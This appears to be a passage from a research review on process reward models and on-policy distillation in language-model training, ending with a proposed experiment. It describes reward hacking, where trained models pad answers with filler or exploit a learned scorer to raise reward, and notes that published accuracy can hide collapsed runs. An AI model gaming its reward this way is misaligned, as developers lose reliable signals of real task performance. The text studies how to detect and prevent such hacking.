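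Combining a PRM with a check on the final answer reduces the danger. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained only on process rewards often contradicted itself and wrote overlong reasoning. A mixture of process and outcome rewards produced fewer catastrophic errors. But hacking can be missing from published accuracy figures. If a run collapsed, Gadetsky and colleagues reported results from the last model saved before the hacking began. This is a fair way to measure what a PRM can contribute, but a developer would need to know when to stop training.

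*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) builds on potential-based reward shaping, which rewards changes in a score instead of the score itself. These changes cancel over an answer, as changes in value do. It proves that its methods prevent the PRM from changing which policy is best. The PRM can still speed up or slow down learning, but it can't make a wrong answer more rewarding than a right one in the long run.

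Thinking Machines Lab's claim that reverse KL is "unhackable" holds in one respect. The student's average score at any prefix can't rise above zero, so the student can't earn unlimited reward from a strange phrase, as it might with a PRM.

The guarantee covers only agreement with the teacher. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the student has no learned scorer to exploit but inherits the teacher's flaws, including any preference for wrong answers.

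The student can also raise its average score with filler, as in the runs described earlier. With a discount of zero, a token gets no credit for leading to filler, so the incentive is weaker than with a PRM that rewards padding directly. No experiment has measured how often the two signals lead to hacking under the same conditions. With either signal, a developer needs a separate check on the answers to notice hacking.

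### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The existing studies usually change the source of the score, its meaning and its unit all at once. A better experiment would use one student, one set of problems and one stronger model that serves as both teacher and judge. The conditions would be:

| What the score measures | Units that share a score |
|---|---|
| The teacher's log-probability minus the student's | Tokens, fixed-length blocks, steps, whole answers |
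| The same teacher's written verdict on correctness | Fixed-length blocks, steps, whole answers |
| Change in the student's chance of success | Fixed-length blocks, steps, whole answers |
| Correctness of the final answer | Whole answers |

Comparing the units in the first row would show whether finer scores help when the information stays the same. Comparing log-probabilities with verdicts over identical steps would show whether judging correctness adds anything to measuring agreement. Comparing steps with blocks of similar length would show how much the position of the boundaries matters. Most studies of segmentation have not separated the effect of their position from the effect of their number.

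Besides measuring accuracy on new problems, researchers should have human graders who don't know how each model was trained count wrong steps in answers that reach the right result, as Uesato and colleagues did. They should repeat each run with several random seeds and continue it well past its peak, so that hacking has time to appear. They should also include one student that often corrects itself and one that rarely does, because PRMs seem to help the latter more.

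Matching the compute would be difficult. A teacher can score all the tokens of a 4,000-token answer in one pass, but the same model would have to generate 16,000 tokens to write a 400-token analysis of each of 40 steps. A student could therefore learn more per answer from step verdicts but less per hour of computing, and the experiment should report both measures.
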